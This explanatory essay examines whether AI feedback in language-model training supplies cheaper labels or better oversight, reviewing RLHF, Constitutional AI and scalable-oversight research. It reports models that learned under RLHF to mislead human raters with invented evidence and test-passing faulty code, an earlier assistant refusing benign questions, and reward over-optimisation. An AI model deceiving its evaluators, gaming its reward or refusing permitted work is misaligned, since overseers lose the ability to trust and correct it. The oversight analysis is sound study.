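# AI feedback in model training: cheaper labels or better oversight?

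## AI feedback and the two claims made for it

AI feedback is a way of training language models in which an AI model, rather than a person, judges which answers are good. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers a model has written to the same prompt, and training moves the model towards the sort of answer they chose. Each comparison produces a preference label, which records which answer the judge thought better. If an AI model supplies some or all of those labels, or gives scores in their place, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced that term in its 2022 paper on Constitutional AI.

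Researchers and developers have made two claims for AI feedback. The label claim is that AI models supply preference labels more cheaply, quickly and consistently than people do. The oversight claim is that AI models can reliably supervise work that people cannot judge. Either claim could be true without the other, and an experiment that settles one may not settle the other.

An AI judge that chose between summaries as people do would save money, while one that reliably found errors in specialised proofs would provide something that no number of ordinary raters could. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, includes a Reddit post by a 20-year-old who wants advice about his first ever date, a cycling trip to the beach the next day. One model's summary leaves out that this is a first date, while another includes it, along with the cycling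 and his nerves. Anyone who has read the post can judge which summary is better, though careful readers will sometimes disagree. Checking a forty-page proof in a specialised branch of mathematics requires training. One step may not follow, and a reader without that training will miss it, especially if the proof is confidently written.

### From two answers to a trained model

Training starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, explain why developers go further. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or safety are hard to pin down in a single correct answer. The rest of the pipeline has four steps:

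1. The developer draws two answers to the same prompt, often from the model itself.
2. A judge marks the better one.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that learns from the labels to give any answer a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

People do the labelling, which accounts for much of the expense. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries, and their training set took contractors thousands of hours, in addition to the time researchers spent instructing the contractors and checking their work.

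The reward model is commonly a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number. The labels never state what that number should be, since they record only choices. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the two:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that judges will choose A 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose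 B. A label for B also has almost three times as strong an effect on the scores as a label for A, because the model gave B the lower probability.

This formula does not take the truth into account. If judges pick the longer of two equally good answers 73 times in 100, the best fit gives the longer one an extra point, and the next step of training will make the model wordy. This is bias, meaning error in a constant direction, and collecting more labels does not correct it. Noise is random error, which narrows the gap between a good answer and a bad one but normally leaves the good one ahead, and it averages out over many labels. Stiennon and colleagues found a bias of this sort in their own reward model when they had people edit summaries to improve them. When the improvements also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward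 model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

In the last step the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its starting point:

$$R = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the probability of answer y to prompt x under the model in training with its probability under the starting model, and β sets how heavily drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised increasingly hard against one of their reward models, people at first liked the summaries more and then less, until higher scores went with summaries people liked less.

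### Where the AI judge comes in

Standard AI feedback changes only step 2. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, it replaces the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that an AI model does. The reward model, the formula and the reinforcement learning stay the same.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe how they collect AI feedback at Google. They give the AI judge instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the text and two candidate answers, and finally a line asking it to name the better one. They take the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word and rescale them to sum to one, which might give 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. Because the order of the answers can sway the model, they ask again with the order reversed and average the results. They can also have the model write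 out its reasons before it chooses. They then train the reward model on these probabilities themselves, which carry a little more information than a single choice.

Lee and colleagues also tried a shorter method, in which the AI judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model. Many later systems work similarly, with a written list of criteria for each prompt. Dropping the reward model removes a source of error, since no second model has to imitate the judge, but it also puts the judge's own mistakes straight into the reward.

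### What the label claim needs

AI labels cost far less than human ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the statisticians' survey, puts a human preference label at about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a label from a leading AI model at under a cent. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) presents AI feedback as a cheaper source of labels where human ones are "scarce, costly, or inconsistent". Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that AI feedback cuts annotation costs with comparable performance.

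The claim that AI feedback provides cheaper labels also requires those labels to be about as good as human ones. This can only be tested on tasks that people can judge, because the comparison needs reliable human labels. The AI doesn't have to match those labels perfectly, since people also disagree with each other. On one set of summary comparisons, the researchers in the OpenAI project agreed with each other 73% of the time, and their contractors agreed with them 77% of the time. An AI judge that matches human labels three times in four therefore agrees with them roughly as often as a second person would. A better test is to train two models that differ only in whether people or an AI wrote the labels, then have people compare the models' answers without knowing which is which. The usual measure is the win rate, which is how often evaluators prefer one model's answers to the other's. A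 win rate near 50% means that they have no overall preference.

A judge can be consistent and still biased, for example by always picking the longer answer. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data. This is a practitioner's generalisation, not a measurement, and the same book warns that human labels also reward flattery and verbosity. But if the rule is even roughly right, the main strength of AI labels, their consistency, does not protect against bias, the error they are most prone to.

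### Why people fail on hard tasks

The oversight claim applies where human labels become unreliable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) collected early evidence of this unreliability. Raters paid per example have a reason to hurry, but more time alone does not solve the problem. In a 2022 study the paper cites, people evaluating model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having no time limit. In another, people overlooked security vulnerabilities that AI coding assistants had introduced, which take expertise to spot.

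Wrong answers can also be persuasive, and RLHF can make them more so. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about passages of some 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and to write programs. They asked people to judge whether the output was correct, allowing three minutes for a question and ten for a program. They checked these judgments against reference answers, which are known to be right independently of the judge under test. The reference answers for the passages came from readers without a time limit, and those for the programs came from full test suites.

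People approved of the models' output more often after training, by between 6 and 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but its correctness barely improved. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The models had learned, without anyone intending it, to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tend to run.

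Three minutes is very little time to read a passage of that length. The reference answers also came from people, but they had time to read, so the reading experiment shows that raters fail when hurried, not that the task is beyond human judgement. Still, raters who are paid by the piece work under similar conditions, and the pipeline turns whatever they approve of into reward.

The way developers handle hard items today fits poorly with the oversight claim. The 2026 text of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that people remain essential at the frontier of model capabilities, and that the better mixtures of labels send the challenging items to people and most of the others to an AI judge. If AI judges were already more reliable than people on hard items, one would expect developers to send those items to the AI judges instead. However, "challenging" may only mean hard for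 the AI judge and manageable for a careful person, in which case the practice is little evidence about tasks that are too hard for both.

### What the oversight claim needs

The goal of better oversight is older than AI feedback. Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they were particularly interested in tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output, and suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate it. Much of the later work is called scalable oversight, a term with more than one meaning.

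To support the claim, an experiment needs tasks on which unaided people fail, together with a reference answer that does not come from the judge. It is hard to meet both requirements, because someone must know the right answer even when the people in the experiment cannot recognise it. A former OpenAI researcher discussed ways to do this in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. Experimenters can check outcomes, for instance by running the code, pay experts who know more than the people in the experiment, or plant a flaw in an existing answer and see whether the judge notices that the altered version is worse. Each method has limits. Many questions have no outcome that anyone could safely test, at some level of difficulty there are no better experts to hire, and planted flaws may not resemble the ones models make on their own.

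The choice of measure matters, as an experiment from the same talk shows. The OpenAI team trained a model to criticise code, using answers into which people had inserted bugs. The critic missed far fewer new bugs of this kind than ordinary ChatGPT did. The team then gave its criticisms to people judging whether a program was correct, and checked their verdicts against real test results. Average accuracy went up, but by too little to rule out chance, so the experiment left open whether the critic helped people reach the right verdict.

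Four questions, then, decide which claim an experiment bears on.

- Could unaided people judge the task? If they could, a good result supports the label claim and goes no further. The answer depends on which people, and on how long they had.
- Was the judge stronger or weaker than the model in training? Lee and colleagues note that fitting a reward model to AI labels is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. With a stronger judge, the gain may simply be the judge's own ability passing down. A developer whose model is already the best available has no stronger judge to turn to.
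- What did the researchers check the labels against? Agreement with human labels can show that an AI judge is as good as people. It cannot show that the judge is better, because wherever the person is wrong and the AI is right, the AI loses a mark. Only an independent reference answer can do that.
- What was the comparison? Beating the model as it was before training shows that the feedback did something. The label claim needs a rival trained on human labels. The oversight claim needs to know how well people, or a cheaper method, would have done on the same task without the AI judge.

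## How "scalable oversight" came to name two problems

Writers often claim in the same sentence that AI feedback makes labels cheaper and that it improves oversight. They do this partly because researchers first used the term "scalable oversight" for a shortage of human time and later for a shortage of human ability. More money would fix the shortage of time but may not help with the shortage of ability.

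### A limited budget of human judgement

Later papers usually credit the term "scalable oversight" to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which describes five problems that could lead a machine learning system to cause accidents. The term refers to one of these, in which the designer knows what the system should aim for, or has a way to find out, such as asking a person, but checking often is impractical.

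The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally its reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designer uses signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained only on visible dirt may learn to hide the mess under the rug, and it may throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers.

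The remedy they discuss at greatest length is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner sees the reward for every attempt at the task (an "episode"). In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward for only a few episodes, although its performance on all of them still counts. Suppose the robot cleans the office 1,000 times and a person inspects 100 of the results. The simplest approach is to learn from only those 100, which is usually very slow. The goal is to learn almost as well as if someone had inspected all 1,000.

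The other 900 attempts are useful because the robot can learn what tends to go with a good inspection. It might find that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation well, and later that checking for visible dirt is even easier and nearly as good. It also has to learn when these proxies fail. A room with a mess under the rug looks clean but would score badly in a real inspection, so occasional inspections give the robot a reason not to put the mess there. The robot could even choose which episodes a person evaluates, so that it learns the most from each inspection. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggest simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes.

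Two of their other suggestions closely resemble later methods. One is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever nobody has evaluated the result, which is roughly what the reward model does in RLHF. The other is hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent receives rare rewards and gives frequent ones to the sub-agents that do the detailed work. Here one learned system already supervises another, and the purpose is to get more training out of a few rewards.

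AI feedback fits this scheme. A label from an AI judge is another cheap proxy, and a few careful human judgements can show where it goes wrong. But this only works if the careful judgements are right. If a person could study the office for a week and still not know whether the robot had done well, there would be no reliable judgements for semi-supervised learning to use.

### Supervising systems that may outperform people

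By 2021 the term had begun to take on a second meaning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) recommends semi-supervised learning as a first step towards scalable oversight, because designers have limited resources for monitoring. For artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, it treats scalable oversight as a matter of safety instead of a way to save data or labour. The worry is that such a system will eventually be clever enough to deceive people without their noticing.

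*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task requires. The goal is supervision that stays reliable when models have knowledge that people lack or are deliberately misleading them. The paper cites the 2016 paper when it introduces the term, and Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote both, but the definition no longer includes the limited budget.

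The change removes the careful inspection that the 2016 remedy relied on, so the methods that Bowman and colleagues discuss are different. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that judging the arguments is easier than judging the answer. Bowman and colleagues' own experiment mixed the two kinds of difficulty. Non-experts answered two sets of questions with help from an unreliable AI assistant. One set required specialised knowledge, and the other was hard because participants had only five minutes for stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

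Both senses are still in use. Yan and Lipton's *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the 2016 problem, that the outputs of new models are so long that checking them takes too much time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) covers both problems, observing that people struggle to supervise an agent that works faster than they can review or outside their expertise.

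### Where surveys put AI feedback

Once "scalable oversight" had two meanings, the term could describe a method that addressed either problem. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey by Ji and colleagues, names two challenges behind scalable oversight: frequent human evaluation costs too much, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate. It then presents AI feedback, alone or combined with human feedback, as a "fundamental framework" for scalable oversight.

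The survey's evidence for the two halves comes from different methods. For replacing human labels, it cites a Google comparison by Lee and colleagues, in which models trained on AI labels performed about as well as those trained on human labels. That experiment used summaries, which people can judge. For tasks that are hard to evaluate, the survey cites work in which AI helped people instead of replacing them, for example by breaking a book into parts for summarising or by pointing out flaws that a reader had missed. These are good reasons to think that AI can cut costs and help people judge difficult work, but they are not evidence that a model working alone can label work that people cannot judge.

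*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, a position paper by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), also classes AI feedback as scalable oversight. It divides scalable oversight into three types: splitting a task into easier parts, having a powerful model produce feedback according to principles that people have written, and debate. Yet it defines scalable oversight as helping "relatively weak overseers" to supervise reliably, and a powerful model that writes the labels is not a weak overseer. The definition fits only if the overseer is the person who wrote the principles. In that case, someone has to show that the model applies them correctly to answers that person cannot assess.

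*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) makes no distinction between the claims, calling AI feedback a scalable oversight approach that gives "more precise oversight of AI outcomes with far fewer human labels". Needing fewer labels is a saving, but greater precision is a claim about accuracy and needs its own evidence. Srivastava and Aggarwal are more careful, noting the savings but adding that when the judge has to assess whether reasoning is correct, its own reasoning ability limits its usefulness.

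Other researchers distinguish the purposes even when the technique is the same. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses "complementary labels", which record only that a particular answer is wrong. Researchers had mostly used such labels to save money. The 2025 paper uses them for problems that no single expert can fully verify, since a specialist who cannot name the right answer may still be able to rule out an answer within their own field.

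Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, distinguishes AI feedback from scalable oversight most clearly. AI feedback changes who supplies the preference labels. Scalable oversight "operates one level up" and concerns whether people and models working together can supervise problems on which people alone do badly. Rawat also points out a drawback of replacing human labels that the usual price comparison leaves out. The preferences in the data then come from whatever produced the labels, and no longer from any sample of people.

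### Do frontier labs use it?

In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield set the 2016 and 2022 definitions side by side in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They acknowledge progress in limited scenarios but report "no documented case" of frontier AI labs using such oversight protocols in production. But the two meanings are hard to keep apart. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite the 2016 work as anticipating output "beyond human comprehension", although that work was about evaluation that costs too much.

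Bodkin and colleagues' finding about production is wrong if AI feedback counts as scalable oversight, as the surveys say it does, because developers already train on large quantities of AI labels. But they evidently mean something narrower by the term, such as debate.

OpenAI provides the strongest evidence against even the narrower finding. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside the company. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz calls this "scalable oversight in practice" and says the term means making sure that people's ability to verify code grows as fast as AI's ability to produce it.

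The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had written entirely by itself in the cloud. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. These figures show that engineers find many of the comments worth acting on, but they do not measure the bugs that the reviewer missed. When Trębacz and colleagues did measure missed bugs, their test contained only problems that people had already identified. The reviewer is also the same underlying model as the one that writes the code, so the two may share blind spots. The deployment is good evidence that AI can help competent engineers get more done in the time they have, but it does not test whether the reviewer would catch errors that those engineers could not recognise.

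OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model that criticises code, and announced that the company was starting to build similar critics into its RLHF preference labelling to help human labellers with mistakes that were becoming too subtle for them. But in December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had been meant for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

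Bodkin and colleagues themselves quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who says that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra" (an OpenAI model) to read what the first one produced. So people at a frontier lab do rely on AI to check AI. The narrower finding still seems right insofar as neither the code reviewer nor the practice roon describes is a documented case of a protocol working where the lab's own experts would fail.

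### The case for a difference of degree

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had made a more general version of this argument in 2024, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. He thinks the more central case of scalable oversight is supervising an AI that takes a great many actions, each of which a person could understand, but only after spending far more time than the developer can spare. People usually picture supervising an AI whose actions have properties too subtle for anyone to understand.

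On this view, the important quantity is the oversight budget per action. If a developer can pay for only five minutes of checking, an action that takes five hours to understand can't be overseen in practice, even though people are well able to understand it. Shlegeris accepts that some actions may be so subtle that checking one would use up the AI project's whole budget, at which point there is no practical difference between "too expensive" and "impossible". But he expects much of the risk to come from early models that are not much smarter than people. It seems implausible to him that a team spending the whole budget on checking a dangerous action by one of these models would miss it, but he finds it quite plausible that the actual checks would.

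Trębacz describes a small case of this. Several times the AI reviewer made a comment on her code that she initially thought was wrong, and she found that it was right only after about an hour of digging. A quick human label would have penalized the AI for a correct answer. Similarly, in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers with enough time could answer questions about the passages that hurried readers got wrong.

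This means cheap labels can improve oversight. Suppose a developer has 20,000 pairs of answers to label and 1,000 hours of expert time. Spread evenly, the experts' time comes to three minutes per pair. If an AI judge labels 19,000 pairs at under a cent each, for less than $190 in total, the experts can spend an hour on each of the 1,000 hard cases that remain. Oversight can improve even if the AI labels are no better than a person's quick judgement, because the hard cases get twenty times as much expert attention. AI labels also arrive quickly, and Shlegeris notes that online training, which updates the model as it goes, works worse when labels come late.

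The saving only helps if someone or something picks out the hard cases for the experts. An AI judge can refer the pairs it is unsure about, but not the ones it gets wrong with confidence. Suppose it is confidently wrong on 4% of its 19,000 labels, or 760 of them. If the experts spend 100 of their hours checking a random sample of 100, they should find about four of these errors. They can then estimate how common the problem is, but they can't identify the other wrong labels unless the four have something recognisable in common.

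Shlegeris also suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, the best way to train them may be to collect far fewer labels and pay much more for each. That would weaken the case for cheap AI labels, whose main attraction is that a developer can have so many of them. An AI judge might still be useful if it spent a long time on each case, but it would have to be accurate as well as cheap.

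The argument therefore supports part of the merged claim. The oversight claim is more modest and easier to test if "tasks that people cannot judge" means tasks they cannot judge within the developer's budget. Researchers can then give a few cases to experts with plenty of time, treat their conclusions as reference answers, and see whether the AI judge does better than hurried people. A good result would support this modest claim, but saving money on easy labels would not, because experts would still be supplying the reliable judgement on the hard ones.

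The argument helps much less when no practical amount of expert time would settle the matter. One reply to Shlegeris's post brings up obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning containing an error that nobody can find. Extra hours may not bring a reviewer any closer to an answer in such cases. The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects that scalable oversight seems to raise a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because the AI that helps with supervision must itself be trustworthy. When time is the only obstacle, experts can solve this by checking a sample of the AI judge's work. But if experts cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one even with plenty of time, they need some other reason to trust the judge, which cheaper labels do not provide.

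## Constitutional AI, 2022

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the paper that gave AI feedback its name, claims that AI feedback can provide both cheaper labels and, under certain conditions, better oversight. Bai and colleagues set out to train a harmless assistant without anyone labelling harmful answers. The first motive they listed was "scaling supervision", by which they meant using AI to help people supervise AI more efficiently.

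Bai and colleagues had two reasons for wanting AI supervision. It might take less effort than collecting human feedback, so that people could concentrate on a small amount of high-quality oversight. AI systems could also already match or beat people at some tasks, and developers would need some way to oversee them. Bai and colleagues thought AI supervision might provide one, if the supervisor's ability grew in proportion to that of the system it supervised and if the supervisor stayed aligned with its developers' goals. The method needs both conditions to hold but does nothing to bring them about, because giving a model a written principle to apply doesn't make it more able or more trustworthy.

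"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" cut human input to an extreme to see whether the method would work at all, but described its ultimate goal as "not to remove human supervision entirely, but to make it more efficient". The paper also warned that because people who label answers see how a model behaves, a developer who needs fewer labels may release a model that nobody has watched closely.

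### From a list of principles to a trained model

The process starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained by ordinary RLHF only to be helpful, so it tends to go along with harmful requests. Bai and colleagues give it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an invented app. The researchers then instruct the same model to criticise its answer, for instance by identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal in it. The model writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Finally, the researchers instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it produces a refusal that gives those reasons.

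The team wrote 16 pairs of critique and revision instructions and drew one pair at random for each of the four rounds per prompt. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, on the revisions from every round. They mixed in helpful answers to ordinary requests so that the model would stay useful. This stage uses no preference labels. Its main purpose is to give reinforcement learning a good starting point, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows.

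AI feedback enters in the second stage. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt meant to provoke a harmful response, and an AI judge reads the conversation, both answers and one principle drawn at random from a second list of 16. Under one principle, the judge chooses the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. Under another, it picks the less harmful answer but avoids any that are too preachy. The judge's choices become the preference labels, and the rest of the pipeline is the same as in RLHF.

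According to the abstract, human oversight came only through the list of principles. This is roughly true for harmlessness, but people still supplied all the helpfulness labels, and the reward model learned from both helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

| Ingredient | From people | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baiting prompts for the first two stages | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
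| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 965,442 |

People therefore made about 43% of the comparisons. Bai and colleagues expected that AI could replace these helpfulness labels too, but left that for later work. Using AI for the other 57%, or 182,831 labels, still saves a lot of money. At the 2026 prices in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people would charge at least about $180,000 for those labels, while a leading AI model would produce them for less than $2,000.

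### How sure a label should be

Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on the judge's probabilities, called soft labels, instead of its bare choices, as Lee and colleagues would later do. Soft labels gave much better results than hard labels, which record only 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the other. The researchers suspected this was because the judge was fairly well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer a 70% chance of being the better one, it was right about 70% of the time.

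The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the choice matters. If a label gives answer A probability q, the penalty on the reward model is lowest when its own prediction is also q, which happens when

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log \frac{q}{1 - q}$$

A label of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between the two scores, a label of 0.8 to a gap of 1.39, and a label of 0.99 to a gap of 4.60. No finite gap matches a hard label of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

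The team had the judge reason step by step before choosing (chain-of-thought), which made larger judges more accurate. But the written reasoning usually settled on one answer, so the judge's probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Assistants trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The team therefore clamped the probabilities, raising anything below 40% to 40% and lowering anything above 60% to 60%. A looser range of 20–80% helped only slightly.

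Clamping limits the gap between two answers' reward scores that any single label can train toward to 0.41, less than a tenth of the gap for a label of 0.99. Nearly all of a reasoning judge's labels started near 0 or 1 and so ended up at 0.4 or 0.6, which left the reward model unable to tell obvious cases from close ones. The labels still recorded which answer the judge preferred, including when it was wrong. A judge that consistently favored effusive sympathy would still push the assistant toward it, though less strongly.

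### What the tests measured

Bai and colleagues tested whether AI judges were good enough to try by measuring how often they picked the better answer in 438 pairs covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models already scored well over 90% on 221 older pairs, so the team wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. Some of these required choosing a helpful and harmless answer over an evasive one. The team compared the AI judges with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

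The AI judges improved with size. Step-by-step reasoning helped the larger ones significantly, and averaging over five attempts at the reasoning added a small further gain. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the judges approached the performance of reward models trained on human labels, and the trend suggested that larger judges would match them.

That trend is encouraging for the label claim. It is weaker evidence on whether a supervisor can keep pace with the system it supervises, because the questions stayed the same while the judges got larger. In practice, a developer with a larger judge usually has a larger model to supervise, whose mistakes may be harder to spot. The researchers had also written and ranked the answers themselves, so every question was one that people could judge. In another test, models had to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones, using 254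 examples. The team had kept only conversations to which two people had both given the lowest possible harm rating or both given the highest.

The main results came from crowdworkers, who held conversations and chose between replies from two models at every turn. The team collected 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness, covering 24 versions of its models. It converted these into Elo scores, in which the gap between two models' scores predicts how often workers prefer one to the other. Assistants trained with AI feedback scored as significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels alone, and they were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Having the judge reason first made the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

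The experiment used crowdworkers' judgments as the standard throughout. It relied on the assumption that ordinary people could recognise a harmful answer, and it had no independent reference answers, so even a perfect result could only have supported the claim that AI feedback provides cheaper labels. Bai and colleagues didn't claim otherwise, and they cited as separate work an experiment from the same year by Bowman and colleagues, which did address tasks that people find hard.

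The design has two strengths as a test of the label claim. First, the judge came from the same series of models as the assistant in training and apparently matched it in size in the largest runs, so the improvement probably didn't come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one. (The judge that reasoned before judging had, however, already been trained on human helpfulness labels.) Second, the team had a comparison model trained on human harmlessness labels, which the label claim requires, but that model had been trained to meet a different standard.

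### A rival trained on older instructions

Anthropic's previous assistant often refused to discuss sensitive topics. When a user asked for the best career path for a woman, it replied that it was unable to respond. The assistant trained with AI feedback suggested following her interests and talents, and mentioned fields including engineering, medicine and law. The earlier refusals came from the human labels. Anthropic had told crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless answer, which favoured refusals because they are about as harmless as an answer can be.

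For the new tests, Bai and colleagues changed the instructions, telling raters to prefer the answer that engaged with the question and explained its objections when two answers were equally harmless. But the rival model's training labels still came from the earlier project, so the new raters marked it down for the evasiveness that earlier raters had rewarded. Most of the earlier raters came from Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, while Surge AI supplied the later ones. The AI judge's labels fit the new instructions better because several of its principles already steered it away from preachy or accusatory answers.

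The change seems to have affected the crowdworkers' ratings. The rival's harmlessness score fell during the later stages of training, which Bai and colleagues attribute to growing evasiveness. A separate measure supports their explanation. They trained a model to estimate how harmful a conversation was, on a scale from 0 to 4, using ratings from people who had tried to provoke harmful answers. They then applied it to 256 answers to each of 64 prompts meant to provoke such answers. By this measure, the rival became steadily less harmful as training went on, as did the assistants trained with AI feedback. The estimates are rough because workers may have used the scale differently, but they suggest that the raters were penalizing refusals rather than harm.

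Another difference is that the models trained with AI feedback started reinforcement learning from a model that had already learned from critiques and revisions, while the comparison model started from a plain pretrained model. Some of their advantage could therefore come from that earlier training rather than from the source of the labels. But the team used the same prompts for reinforcement learning in every run, which removes one possible difference.

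A fair comparison would start both models from the same point and have people label the same pairs of answers under the new instructions. Lee and colleagues at Google later came closer to that design. The 2022 experiment showed that a developer could train an assistant that raters found both harmless and willing to engage, without any human labels for harm. It left open whether human labels collected for the same purpose would have done as well or better.

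### Wrong critiques and unwanted reassurance

The written critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example, a user asks for advice on stealing from a grocery store. By the third revision, the assistant condemns theft and recommends food banks, which seems good enough. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing suggests that a child is asking. The next revision leaves out that theft is against the law.

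Revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critiques and had the model revise its answer directly, small models did worse, but large ones showed no noticeable difference. These results rest on scores from a reward model trained on human labels, which Bai and colleagues warn becomes less reliable at high scores, so small differences may not mean much.

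Most of the improvement seems to have come from simply telling a large model to remove harmful content. The team kept the critiques anyway because they might make the model's reasoning easier to see. I put little weight on that benefit because a critique could be wrong without affecting the result. Inaccurate critiques are a more serious problem for the oversight claim, since the people who need a critique are those who cannot judge the answer themselves.

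Too much reinforcement learning caused a different problem. The assistant became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added the same reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers. When one user asked whether white people were superior to other races, it told the user that they were valued exactly as they were. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same over-optimisation with summaries.

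Bai and colleagues tried to keep the assistant from overreacting and repeating the same sentences by rewording some principles, using many principles instead of one, and softening the labels. They judged the results largely by reading the answers, which was good enough here because anyone who reads a few in a row will notice a repeated sentence. Reading would be much less useful for detecting a problem that appears only in work the assistant's developers cannot follow.

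### What written principles add

Constitutional AI also puts the developer's aims in writing, an advantage that has little to do with cheap labels or with supervising difficult work. In RLHF, those aims are spread over tens of thousands of individual labels, which are often private and too numerous for anyone to read and summarize. The sixteen short principles in Constitutional AI fit on a page or two, so anyone can read them and object.

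The developer can also change the principles. When Anthropic changed its policy on evasive answers, the human labels used to train the rival model became outdated. To update them, the company would have had to instruct a new set of workers and collect the comparisons again. With an AI judge, the developer only has to reword a principle and run the data through again. Bai and colleagues listed this faster turnaround among their motives.

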